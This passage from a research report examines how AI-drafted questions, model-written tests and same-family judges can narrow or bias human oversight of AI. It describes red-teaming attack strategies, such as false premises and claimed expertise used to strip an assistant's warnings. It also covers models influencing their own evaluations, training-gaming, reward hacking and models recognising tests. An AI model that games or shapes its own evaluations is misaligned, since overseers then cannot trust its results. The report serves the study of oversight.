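Researchers have recently run trials similar to the flight simulator and mammogram experiments, but with chatbots. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six fictional patients in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ordinary recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult ones with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

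The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. About 70% of the physicians chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the second group's recommendations were sound, so the flawed advice in the other three cases probably lowered scores there by more than the average gap. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

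In a trial of online fact-checking, *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) had 261 people use a search engine to answer a health question, such as whether traction helps with low back pain. Of those who saw ordinary search results, 65.9% answered correctly, compared with 43.2% of those who saw an AI-written overview above the results that the researchers had set up to give the wrong answer.

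A third group saw the same overview and also had a chatbot that asked questions meant to help them judge their sources, but would not answer the health question itself. In this group 52.2% answered correctly, which was not a reliable improvement. Users talked to the chatbot for about three minutes on average, usually before searching. Only 42% then opened any search result, compared with 64% of people who saw the overview alone and 85% of those with ordinary results. People who opened a result were right more often, so the chatbot's questions may have used up time and patience that users needed for checking.

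### When the AI drafts the questions for checking its own answer

The main experiment in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an overseer's position, because some participants evaluated a model's output with the help of questions the model had drafted. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers in Britain and gave each of them 48 problems, each with two possible answers, in contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from or into the invented language Lojban. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer, learned that such answers were right most but not all of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching each problem online. For each problem, half of them also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

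The drafted questions did not help. Freelancers who received them got 73% of the problems right, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so people who accepted every answer without research would have done just as well. After their research, freelancers in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, though their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as a sign it was correct.

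Experts then examined the questions GPT-4 had drafted for the 12 problems it got wrong. For each problem, at least one of the six questions was likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. But on average only 39% of the questions were that useful, and even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, only 55% were. So the freelancers had at least one useful question for each problem but no reliable way to identify it. A newer model might draft better questions, since this version of GPT-4 dates from 2023. The freelancers also knew little about the subjects, whereas an experienced evaluator would know them.

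### When people ignore good advice

People also fail to benefit from correct advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, physicians with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for those using conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians using conventional resources. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* found that 1,298 members of the public also did worse with a model's help than the model did alone. In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who could question a chatbot freely got 69% of difficult problems right, while the chatbot alone got 75%.

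These people did not simply follow the machine's advice. Some may have rejected good advice, while others may never have got it out of the model. According to Goddard, researchers in medicine have deliberately studied the under-use of computer advice far more than over-reliance on it. An official who deleted a drafted question about an unfamiliar danger because it looked far-fetched would be under-using the draft, and would lose coverage of that danger.

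*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the physicians were not copying the chatbot wholesale, but it does not show whether they would have caught its mistakes, because the researchers did not plant any.

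### Who answers for the result

Holding people responsible for the outcome might make them check more. According to *Check the box!*, which is about AI in hiring, automation bias fell in flight simulations when people were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But when Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots, it made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Feeling accountable may have made these pilots more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place.

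The faults an official catches probably also depend on what they can be blamed for. An official who will be blamed for a badly worded question has a reason to check the draft's wording, but they have a reason to look for missing subjects only if they will also be blamed when the regulator overlooks something. No known study has tested this with AI-drafted questions.

### From wrong answers to missing questions

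In all the trials with deliberately wrong advice, people could check the advice against something else, such as a gauge, a medical image or a search result. An official can check parts of a drafted question in the same way, for instance by looking up a legal duty it mentions. But if the draft leaves out a subject, the official has no statement to look up. A missing subject is therefore more like an omission error, and telling officials to verify the draft will probably help less than telling doctors to verify a diagnosis. This is an inference from other tasks, since none of these experiments measured how often people notice a question missing from an AI-drafted list.

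Omission errors could be more common with drafted questions than in the simulator. Students could see from the gauges an event that the aid had missed, but officials have no comparable way to see that a draft has left out a subject. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to corroborate, and completeness is especially hard to corroborate. Students who thought that the aid often gave wrong instructions made fewer errors, but officials may not learn to be wary, because they may never find out what a draft left out.

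Other differences favour the official, who has an afternoon instead of ten seconds and no joystick to operate. More importantly, students without an aid caught 97% of the events that the aid missed, so students with one had a lot to lose by relying on it. An official starting from a blank page would not think of as many as 97% of the matters worth examining, so a draft may add more ideas than it displaces. The gap between miss rates of 41% and 3% is therefore weak evidence of how much a draft would narrow an official's questions.

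Researchers could measure this by adapting the simulator experiment. They would remove an important subject from an AI-drafted list of questions, give the list to some officials and a blank page to others, and count how many in each group asked about that subject. They would also need to count the other subjects each group covered.

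## What do human auditors do with AI-drafted questions?

No published study appears to have run that experiment, but one by Park and colleagues comes close, because the same people audited a shopping assistant both with and without AI-drafted prompts. In February 2026, the researchers recruited 71 students from one course at an American university, most of whom had never tried to make an AI system misbehave. They showed the students the software, explained eight types of failure, such as unsafe recommendations and invented product details, and demonstrated one or two attacks.

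Each student then had 12 minutes to find as many failures as possible with AI help, and another 12 minutes without it. About half did the assisted round first, so practice should not favour either round. In the unassisted round, students wrote every prompt, judged the replies and reported on each conversation themselves. In the assisted round, AI agents offered to do part of each job.

### How the drafter worked

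A student first chose a product and the types of failure to look for, and could also describe an imaginary shopper. Optional helpers could suggest any of these. The drafter had a list of 11 attack strategies, each matched to the failures it tends to expose. It returned three prompts, each using a different strategy and accompanied by a sentence explaining its purpose.

One strategy is to build a false claim into the question, such as that melatonin gummies are completely safe, before asking how many to give a six-year-old. Another is to claim professional expertise so that the assistant will drop its warnings. To test for unsafe advice, the drafter might write as someone whose mother can't afford her medication and ask which supplements the mother could take instead.

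This version of the software mostly handled single messages. The researchers added suggestions for follow-up questions only after the experiment, so the results don't show how AI drafts affect what people ask next.

### Who used the suggestions

In the assisted round, 33 students (46.5%) sent only prompts that the AI had suggested, 21 (29.6%) sent only their own, and 17 (23.9%) sent both. Students wrote 248 prompts in the unassisted round. In the assisted round, they wrote 132 and sent 178 suggestions. The suggestions therefore added 62 prompts to the total and replaced about 116 that students might otherwise have written. We can't tell from these counts whether students would have tried anything different in those 116 prompts.

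In a survey afterwards, 24 students said the drafter had helped them consider attacks they might not have imagined, while ten said their own prompts were more creative or effective. One said the suggestions were a good starting point for someone with no ideas, but not much use to someone who already had a clear one. Six students felt drawn into one style. After using a few of the AI's prompts, one of them started to write their own "that followed a similar style", and another wondered whether seeing examples early on had constrained them.

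### Success rates

The average student's success rate rose from 4.0% without AI help to 14.2% with it. Thirty students did better with help and six did worse. The other 35 had no successes in either round.

| Prompts | Sent | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' own, unassisted round | 248 | 11 | 4.4% |
| Students' own, assisted round | 132 | 17 | 12.9% |
| AI suggestions, assisted round | 178 | 34 | 19.1% |

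In the assisted round, the gap in success rates between the AI's prompts and the students' own was small enough to be due to chance. The difference between rounds was larger, with the students' own prompts succeeding about three times as often when AI help was available. Students may have learned from the AI's suggestions, and one said that writing prompts became much easier after practicing with them. But only 38 students wrote any prompts of their own in the assisted round, and they may have been better at writing prompts than the rest.

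The increase may also come partly from how students judged the replies. In the assisted round, a second AI agent flagged possible failures and a third drafted the report, even when the student had written the prompt. Students submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. The researchers then had a language model read each student's reflections and report to judge whether the student thought the attack had worked. In the assisted round, this model was therefore often reading text written by another AI. Students also rated 43% of the assisted exchanges as high or critical in severity, compared with 14% of the unassisted ones.

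The second agent flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted exchanges, but only 51 counted as successes, so the success figures do not simply repeat the AI's judgement. Still, no independent expert reviewed the conversations. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may come from both better attacks and changes in how students interpreted the replies.

Nearly a third of students ignored the AI's suggested prompts, but hardly any edited its draft reports. A student who uses a suggested prompt still has to see what happens and decide what it means, while a drafted report already describes both. One student said of prompting with AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it", which sounds more like the automation bias seen in the flight simulator than like anything students said about choosing prompts.

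### Breadth for one student and for the class

A success rate is a poor guide to coverage, because a tester who repeats one effective trick may succeed often but examine only one problem. Park and colleagues measured variety separately, by counting how many strategies, product categories and types of failure each student tried.

| Average per student | Unassisted | Assisted | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
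| Prompts sent | 3.5 | 4.4 | 25% |
| Attack strategies | 2.5 | 3.3 | 32% |
| Product categories | 2.5 | 3.1 | 24% |
| Types of failure | 2.4 | 2.6 | 8% |

Students tried more strategies and product categories in the assisted round, but they also sent more prompts. The number of product categories rose almost exactly in proportion to the number of prompts, and the number of strategies rose only slightly faster. This may still be a small gain in variety, because people who send more prompts usually start to repeat themselves. The increase in types of failure was too small to rule out chance.

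Types of failure are the closest of these measures to coverage, because they describe what might be wrong with the assistant, while strategies are ways of finding out. The AI drafts therefore mainly changed how students asked questions. This is partly because the experiment had students choose the types of failure before the drafter wrote anything. It provides little evidence about cases where the AI also chooses the subjects, such as when an official asks a chatbot for twelve questions to put to a developer.

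In the unassisted round, the class had together tried every strategy and type of failure on the researchers' lists, so AI help could not widen its overall coverage. The drafts did lead more students to try the rarer strategies. Only two students had claimed professional credentials without help, and only two had tried to extract private information, whereas at least four tried each strategy in the assisted round. This matters more to a regulator with one official assigned than to a company that can recruit 71 testers.

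The measure of strategies also favours the drafter, because software classified everyone's prompts using the same list of strategies that the drafter had been told to use. If a student had invented a new kind of attack, the software would have labelled it only as "other". Neither round could reveal a type of failure outside the researchers' eight.

Even in the unassisted round, students had some guidance, since they had just seen the list of failures and an example attack. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed the instructions for 228 exercises in which people or AI systems tried to make a model misbehave. Some asked for any bad behaviour, while others named a single risk. They conclude that such instructions limit which harms an exercise can find, so a person's brief may narrow an audit before any AI drafts a question.

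Professionals also report that drafts give them ideas. In *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), 11 industry practitioners wrote fictional characters, and an AI rewrote test prompts from those characters' perspectives. The practitioners said this led them to attacks they would not have thought of, even when they did not follow the suggestions closely. They were more reluctant to make a prompt more harmful when they had written the character in the first person, which can narrow a test regardless of the AI's ideas. Their accounts are evidence that the tool stimulated ideas, but only weak evidence that it improved coverage, because there is no count of what they would have covered alone.

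Park and colleagues had four practitioners who evaluate AI for an e-commerce company review the students' audits. One warned that generated prompts can "converge upon averages", but thought they could add to a test set as long as people still decided what to test and what the results meant.

### The competence shadow

A specialist has more ideas for an AI draft to displace than a student with 12 minutes and no experience. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that AI drafts can make experienced safety engineers worse at finding hazards, and sets out a mathematical model of how this might happen. For a robot that cares for elderly people at home, for example, an AI system might list collisions and mechanical faults but overlook what happens when a user with dementia doesn't understand a warning signal. Siddique uses "competence shadow" to mean the hazards that people fail to consider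 because they worked from the AI's analysis. This is similar to narrowing in an overseer's questions.

Siddique divides competence in safety engineering into five parts: knowledge of the machine, knowledge of safety standards, experience of how systems fail in practice, understanding of where people will use the machine, and judgement about risk. Siddique says current AI systems are strongest on standards and documents and weaker on the last three parts. An engineer who starts from an AI's draft may inherit the same gaps.

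The model has four mechanisms, and each leaves the engineer with only part of their usual ability to find hazards that the AI missed.

| Mechanism | Effect on the engineer | Share of ability left |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The draft's categories make other kinds of hazard harder to think of | 0.8 |
| Attention | Checking the draft uses up time for finding gaps | 0.3 |
| Confidence | The engineer drops some findings because the AI did not make them | 0.7 |
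| Time pressure | Managers shorten the analysis because the AI drafts quickly | 0.6 |

Siddique multiplies these shares together, which leaves the engineer with about 10% of their usual ability. The share of all hazards found, which is the same thing as coverage, is then:

share found = AI's share + (1 − AI's share) × ability left × engineer's usual share

Suppose a robot has 100 hazards. In Siddique's example, the engineer would find 85 of them alone and the AI would find 65. If the AI's draft had no effect on the engineer, they would find about 30 of the 35 hazards the AI missed, for a total of 95. If the draft left them with only 10% of their ability to find those hazards, they would find about 3, for a total of 68, which is 17 fewer than the engineer would have found alone.

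The result depends heavily on how well the engineer can still find what the AI missed. With the other numbers unchanged, the draft does harm only if the engineer keeps less than about 67% of that ability. But a beginner who would find 50 hazards alone gains from a draft with 65 even if they add nothing, provided they keep what is there. This fits the idea that drafts help novices most.

### What the model derives and what it assumes

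The formula follows from Siddique's definitions, but Siddique says that the four shares in it are illustrative and calls for experiments to measure them. Multiplying the shares also assumes that the losses from the four mechanisms never overlap, and the formula assumes that hazards the AI missed are no harder than others for the engineer to find.

The figure for attention accounts for the largest loss, and it is probably too low even if Siddique is right about how engineers spend their time. Siddique estimates that they spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking the draft, and assumes that an engineer with 30% of the time to explore finds 30% as much. People usually find the most obvious problems first, so the loss should be smaller. The closest measured figure comes from Park and colleagues, whose students wrote 53% as many prompts of their own when they had suggestions as when they had none.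 However, that figure counts prompts written by beginners, not hazards found by engineers.

The arithmetic also has problems. Siddique says that a draft does no harm in this example if the AI finds at least 74% of hazards alone, but the paper's own formula gives about 84%. Siddique also compares one engineer who reviews a draft (68%) with three people who make their lists independently of the AI and then combine them (88%). With three reviewers, the 68% would rise to about 73%.

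With one person, the formula for independent lists gives 84%, less than the 85% the person would find alone. That can't be right, because adding the AI's list can't remove anything from the person's. The error comes from a deduction for blind spots that people and the AI share, which Siddique applies only to this arrangement. Separate lists may well be better than a shared draft, as the research on group recall suggests, but these figures do not show by how much.

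In the model's other two arrangements, the AI handles only formatting and paperwork (84%), or the engineer writes a list before the AI adds to it (90%). Siddique concludes that how people divide the work determines whether AI helps. The main support from outside the model is a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The experiment shows that AI help can make professionals perform worse, but it mostly compared kinds of task, not ways of dividing the same task.

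Engineers reviewing an AI's draft is still a realistic concern. Part of the analysis in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* started from accident scenarios that a language model drafted, and nobody has measured what the researchers would have found without them.

### Narrower questions to a chatbot

An official's request for a draft is itself a question, and people may ask chatbots narrower questions than they ask search engines. In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) asked 80 people to learn about nutrition and meal planning over eight days. Half used ChatGPT and half used Google Search with its AI summaries removed. Participants spent at least ten minutes a day learning and described their searches in a diary.

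About 33% of the ChatGPT users' diary entries described starting with a narrow question, compared with 4% of the Google users'. One ChatGPT user gave their rough height, weight and activity level and asked how much of each nutrient to eat, while a Google user looked up how much of each nutrient a balanced meal should contain. Casual browsing appeared in 9% of the ChatGPT entries and 44% of the Google ones. The ChatGPT users pursued their own follow-up questions slightly more often, in 37% of entries compared with 28%, so they may have explored fewer subjects in more depth.

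The ChatGPT users scored 11.6 on a final test and the Google users 12.9, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was clearer on some questions, such as one comparing animal and plant protein, which 21% of ChatGPT users and 57% of Google users answered correctly. One ChatGPT user had noticed that the chatbot "automatically assumes that everyone eats meat", which might explain this result. The researchers compared results on individual questions only as an exploratory check.

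Only 14 ChatGPT users and 21 Google users finished the study, and those who stayed may have differed from those who left. Mittal and colleagues also caution against treating the diary counts as precise measurements. The pattern is still relevant to an official drafting questions. If the official asks for questions about how a model refuses harmful requests, even an excellent drafter will return a list about refusals, because the official has already narrowed the topic.

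A much larger experiment suggests the opposite. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) compared more than 71,000 searches by news readers, some of whom received AI answers along with ordinary results. Readers with AI answers followed 21.6% of their searches with another search, compared with 10.4% for the others, and the paper reports that the answers made readers' collective attention more diverse. Access to ordinary results may explain part of the contrast with the ChatGPT users, who had only the chatbot. But a second search may not be about a new subject, and news readers don't have to decide what a regulator should examine.

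### When the AI speaks first

Someone who doesn't know what to ask may explore more if the AI starts the conversation. Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, tested this with 28 social media users. Each person had 15 minutes to explore a feed in which about 80% of posts came from two categories, such as food and fashion. For half of them, the AI described what dominated the feed and offered a few directions to click on. The other half had a chat window where the AI asked how it could help and waited for a reply.

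People in the first group looked at posts from an average of 7.4 categories, compared with 4.1 in the second. The same people had looked at about 2.8 categories when they had only the feed, and 4.6 when they had a search bar. Seven people, half of the second group, did not open the chat window in the first five minutes, and four of them said they hadn't known what to say. The AI's options solved that problem, and one person compared them to "a menu at a restaurant you've never been to".

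The experiment was small and lasted a single session. After people chose a direction, the system also added new kinds of post to their feed, so some of the extra variety came from its choices rather than their own ideas about what to look for. In their first exchange with the AI, 13 of the 14 people only clicked on the options it offered, much as people in opinion surveys tend to pick from a printed list. Yet they felt just as much in control as the people with the chat window, and felt more strongly that they were actively exploring. An official's sense of having directed an audit may be an equally unreliable guide to who chose its subjects.

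Xie and Qi's system could calculate which categories of post the feed was missing, because every post in its collection belonged to one of 14 known categories. A chatbot that drafts questions about a new AI model lacks this advantage, because it has no complete list of what could be wrong with the model.

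## Are tests easier on the model that wrote them?

Sometimes the drafter is also the target model, or an earlier version of it. An honest student who sets their own exam will probably do well, because they will ask about what they know. A language model can gain a similar advantage, called self-bias. Researchers have measured it mainly in translation, maths and general knowledge, where good answers are easier to identify than in safety tests.

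### Three translators and three tests

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, measured self-bias in Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, three leading models of the time. Each model wrote 200 short texts in each of Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, four languages that models handle less well than English. All three models then translated every text into English, and the model that had written a text graded its translations. The researchers ranked the translations of each text by grade, with 1 as the best, and averaged the ranks.

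| Model being ranked | On Gemini's test | On GPT's test | On Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Every model came first on its own test. Claude came last on both of the others. The formula for self-bias compares these results:

self-bias = a model's average rank on its own test − its average rank on the other models' tests

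Claude's self-bias was 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782) ÷ 2, or −0.550. A negative figure means the model does better on its own test than on the others. Gemini's self-bias was −0.261 and GPT's was −0.294.

The formula can mislead because it uses the other models' tests as a stand-in for true quality. Suppose three models are equally good and never tie. Gemini and GPT always come first on their own tests, while Claude's test is perfectly fair. Claude would have an average rank of 2 on its own test and 2.5 on the other two, so the formula would give it a self-bias of −0.5. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they measure a model's preference for itself relative to its peers, not relative to true quality. But if all three tests had been fair, all three figures would have been close to zero, so at least some of the tests favoured the models that wrote them.

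### Writing the questions and grading the answers

A model that writes a test and grades it can favour itself at both steps. To separate the two effects, Xu and colleagues rescored the translations with an independent grading program, so any remaining self-bias had to come from the texts. They also had the models grade translations of texts that people had written.

| Who does what | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
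|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes, independent program grades | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| People write, model grades | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Model writes and grades | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

When Claude only wrote the texts, its advantage was 0.093, which Xu and colleagues do not report as statistically significant. When it also did the grading, its advantage rose to 0.550, so grading added about five sixths of the total. Most of GPT-4.1's advantage, by contrast, was already present when the independent program did the grading. An overseer who can replace the model in only one job, writing or grading, therefore can't assume that the same choice is best for every model.

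Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound each other, but in their figures Gemini and GPT favoured themselves more when grading texts by people than when grading their own. The texts came from different collections, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the two biases clearly don't simply add together.

### Why the questions suit their author

The researchers had tried to vary the texts by giving each request a topic, a length and a style chosen at random from long lists. One request might call for a short, humorous text about robotics. Even so, each model's texts on different topics resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts.

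The models repeated themselves most in their weakest languages. Gemini got stuck repeating the same phrases in 22.3% of its texts and GPT in 5.8%, while Claude never did. An Aymara text that Gemini wrote about mobile phones repeated one word more than 50 times. When Gemini translated this text, it dropped the repetition and produced a sensible English paragraph. Gemini did this with 19% of its faulty Bemba texts, GPT with 14% of them, and Claude with 5%. Gemini's test therefore partly measured how well a model handles Gemini's mistakes.

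Models also avoided writing what they could not translate well, because the main experiment had each model write a text and its reference translation together. An automatic error score for Gemini's Bemba texts was 2.73 when it wrote both together and 8.49 when it wrote only the text. The difference was much smaller for GPT and Claude, and these scores do not show whether the texts also became easier for the other models. Self-bias persisted when the models wrote texts without translations, so avoidance does not fully explain it.

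Choosing more varied texts reduced self-bias. When the independent program graded, Claude's self-bias was −0.205 on its 50 most repetitive texts and 0.045 on its 50 most varied. Gemini's and GPT's self-bias was about a third smaller on the varied texts. But when Claude graded, its self-bias was still −0.600 on the varied texts, so choosing varied texts did little to correct for the grader's bias.

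Most overseers will draft questions in English or another widely used language, where the problem is probably smaller. When the models wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias never exceeded 0.15 in either direction. Xu and colleagues also tried open-ended questions like those people ask chatbots, and describe self-bias as near zero in English and Korean. That is true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT's self-bias was −0.205 in English, almost the same as its −0.218 in Bemba.

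Self-bias also matters less when the models under test differ greatly in quality. The three leading models mostly agreed on how to rank three weaker ones, although GPT-4.1 favoured one of them, Qwen3-32B. Self-bias is a bigger concern when a developer compares its new model with its closest rival.

### Mistakes in the answer key

In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) used human-written tests as the standard instead of the other models' tests. They divided each model's score by the average score of a group of models, first on the test it had written and then on the human-written one. The model's self-bias is the first result minus the second, so here a positive figure means an advantage. Across seven models, self-bias averaged 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in language understanding. If the other models average 60 marks out of 100, an advantage of 0.103 is worth about six marks.

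Human-written tests are an imperfect standard because some models had apparently seen the questions during training. This raised their scores on those tests, which made them look less biased towards tests they had written themselves.

The largest cause of self-bias was wrong answers in the models' own answer keys. If a model records a wrong answer to a maths problem it wrote, then makes the same mistake when it takes the test, it gains a mark, while a model that answers correctly loses one. Yuan and colleagues attribute 67% of self-bias in maths and 80% in language understanding to these shared mistakes. The rest came from models choosing subjects they were good at and phrasing questions in a familiar style. The estimate for choice of subject is less certain because OpenAI's o3-mini reworded and answered the questions in place of people.

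Yuan and colleagues tried to reduce self-bias by having several models pool their ideas for topics, rephrase one another's questions and check one another's answers. Software then combined the models' tests, giving more weight to those that ranked models much as the combined test did. This cut average self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009 and raised the correlation with results on human-written tests from 0.655 to 0.833, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The method used about 30% more computing, measured by the amount of text the models processed.

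Most of the reduction came from combining the tests. In one set of maths experiments, sharing topics, phrasing and answers lowered self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Combining the tests then lowered it to 0.022, and the weighting lowered it to 0.014. The drop from combining is largely arithmetic, because a model that wrote a fifth of the questions has an advantage on only a fifth of the test. The weighting treats agreement as a sign of quality, so it would not correct a mistake that all the models made.

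### From ability to safety

Both studies measured ability, and being bad at Bemba doesn't make a model dishonest or dangerous. In a safety test, self-bias could go either way. A model might write scenarios that it handles well, or it might be unusually good at finding situations in which it misbehaves. Slater and colleagues' audits offer weak evidence for the second possibility. When Grok 4.5 had nothing extra to read, it elicited somewhat more reward hacking from itself than from DeepSeek V4 Flash, while GPT-5.6 Sol found no difference between the two.

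Model-written safety questions can also be flawed regardless of which model takes the test. In 2024 researchers re-examined about 24,500 multiple-choice questions from Perez and colleagues' project, covering 16 subjects such as the desire for power or survival. People had written about a third of the questions and models the rest. Models' answers to the two kinds of question differed by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku, which suggests that the two kinds didn't measure the same tendency. In the most extreme case, Haiku appeared to seek power in 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

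Some of the model-written questions gave away the answer, with notes such as "DON'T PICK THIS" beside an option. Others had options but no question, or appeared ten times or more. The answer keys for the questions on seeking power and wealth were reversed. That would turn a result of 12% into 88%, so it could explain most of Haiku's gap on power-seeking unless the researchers had already corrected it.

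The human-written questions were not clearly better than the model-written ones, since a judge model, GPT-4o mini, gave them an average of 7.2 out of 10 for quality and the model-written ones 8.1. When the researchers had a newer model write replacements, the gap in answers shrank to two or three points, but only after they told it to cover the topics in the human-written questions. The original disagreement therefore came partly from people and models asking about different aspects of the same tendency.

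### A model that helped to test itself

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic used the model extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's *System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release. It acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with aims its developer did not intend, could influence the systems that measure its abilities. It also warned that hurried teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

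The company thought the risk was not significant because it considered its training methods unlikely to produce a model with dangerous and coherent aims of its own, and because it had found no evidence of such aims in Opus 4.6. Critics call this reasoning circular, since some of the evidence came from tests that the model had helped to repair. The criticism is fair, but it does not apply to all the evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute and other outside groups also tested the model, although one of them, Apollo Research, could not reach a firm conclusion because the model so often recognised that it was being tested.

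Both of Anthropic's reasons concern deliberate manipulation, but self-bias doesn't require intent. A model that reuses its favourite phrases, or makes the same arithmetical mistake twice, gains an advantage by accident, and none of the translation or maths results is evidence of manipulation. An honest but careless bug fix could also distort a test. Anthropic could therefore be right about the model's aims and still have a test that makes the model look better than it is.

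The problems also call for different checks. Self-bias leaves a regular pattern that overseers can find by comparing a model's test with tests written by people or other models. A model trying to hide its influence might leave no such pattern, so overseers would also need to know who changed the test and why.

The disclosure concerns code and analysis, not the drafting of questions. In Anthropic's main audit of Opus 4.6, researchers from a range of backgrounds brainstormed the roughly 770 seed instructions. The auditor and judge were versions of an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, that lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests.

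In a supplementary exercise, however, a model did choose what to investigate. Twenty auditor agents examined Opus 4.6, then a model read their findings and proposed twenty new lines of inquiry for the next group. Anthropic repeated this about fifty times. One finding was that Opus 4.6 reliably refused plain requests for help making illegal drugs but occasionally complied when a request resembled an advanced exam question. Anthropic says the exercise clarified several known kinds of failure and produced nothing broadly inconsistent with the main audit. This suggests that the model's questions did more to clarify known problems than to uncover new ones, although there may have been few new ones to find.

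### Judges from the same family

Using an older Claude model as the judge prevents a model from marking its own work, but critics argue that the two models may be too alike. Their main example is a later model, Claude Opus 4.8. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, summarised records of Opus 4.8's training, took part in the audits and scored how well the new model followed Anthropic's written principles. If both models have the same idea of what counts as misbehaviour, their agreement may reflect that similarity more than the new model's safety.

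Anthropic checked whether the judge gave higher scores to work labelled as Claude's, and did not consider this a major influence on the results. The critics reply that this check can detect a preference for the name but not mistakes that the judge and the target model share. The wrong answer keys in Yuan and colleagues' tests support the critics' concern, since shared mistakes mattered far more than shared style. But in those tests each model shared mistakes with itself, and neither study reports how much bias passes from one model to its successor.

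Using an older model as the judge could even put the new model at a disadvantage. Opus 4.5 judged both itself and Opus 4.6, and Anthropic reported that the two had similar rates of misaligned behaviour. If Opus 4.5 favoured its own style, Opus 4.6 may have behaved slightly better than the comparison suggests. According to *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor when it scores better on a set of tests, and using the predecessor as the judge could bias that comparison.

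Anthropic used a wider range of judges when it compared Opus 4.6 with other companies' models. It ran Petri with one auditor model of its own and one from OpenAI, and averaged scores from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judges. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the top on the safety measures. Any bias toward Opus 4.6 in the Claude judge would have affected only a third of each score. But judges from different companies may still share assumptions, because developers train their models on much of the same text.

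A model from the same family can also identify what its developers left out. Anthropic let another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, read a nearly final draft of the report on Opus 4.8 and staff discussions about it. Mythos Preview wrote that the assessment was mostly accurate, but that the report should acknowledge the lack of tests for training-gaming, in which a model behaves well during training for strategic reasons.

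### What Anthropic has changed since

Anthropic has become less confident about its models' aims since February. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, raised the company's assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company cited greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the assessment at "low". A low risk is still reassuring, but the first of the two reasons Anthropic gave in February now has less support.

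Meanwhile, Anthropic has given Claude more of the assessment work. The company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's review of Anthropic's case that the risk from misalignment is low. In October, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) described a system in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation immediately after replying.

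At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated as potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones. Self-assessment also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. Here the model grades conversations rather than drafting questions, and it mainly looks for misconduct by users, so it has less reason to be lenient than when it judges its own behaviour. Anthropic can also estimate how much self-assessment misses by comparing it with the separate classifier. A developer that lets a model write its own test can learn something similar by comparing the results with those from a test that people wrote.

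Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. The company says that evaluators should not hold shares in a developer they assess. That addresses financial independence, but if METR's staff asked one Claude model to draft questions about another, any habits or blind spots the two models shared could enter the outside assessment too.

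## How much control does the proposer of questions have over the approver?

An overseer who asks an AI system for questions can reject any of them, but political scientists have reasons to doubt that this gives the overseer full control. Since the 1960s they have studied agenda-setting, or influence over which matters people consider. Most of this work is about voters, committees and television audiences, who, like the overseer, have to judge what somebody else puts in front of them.

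### Keeping matters off the table

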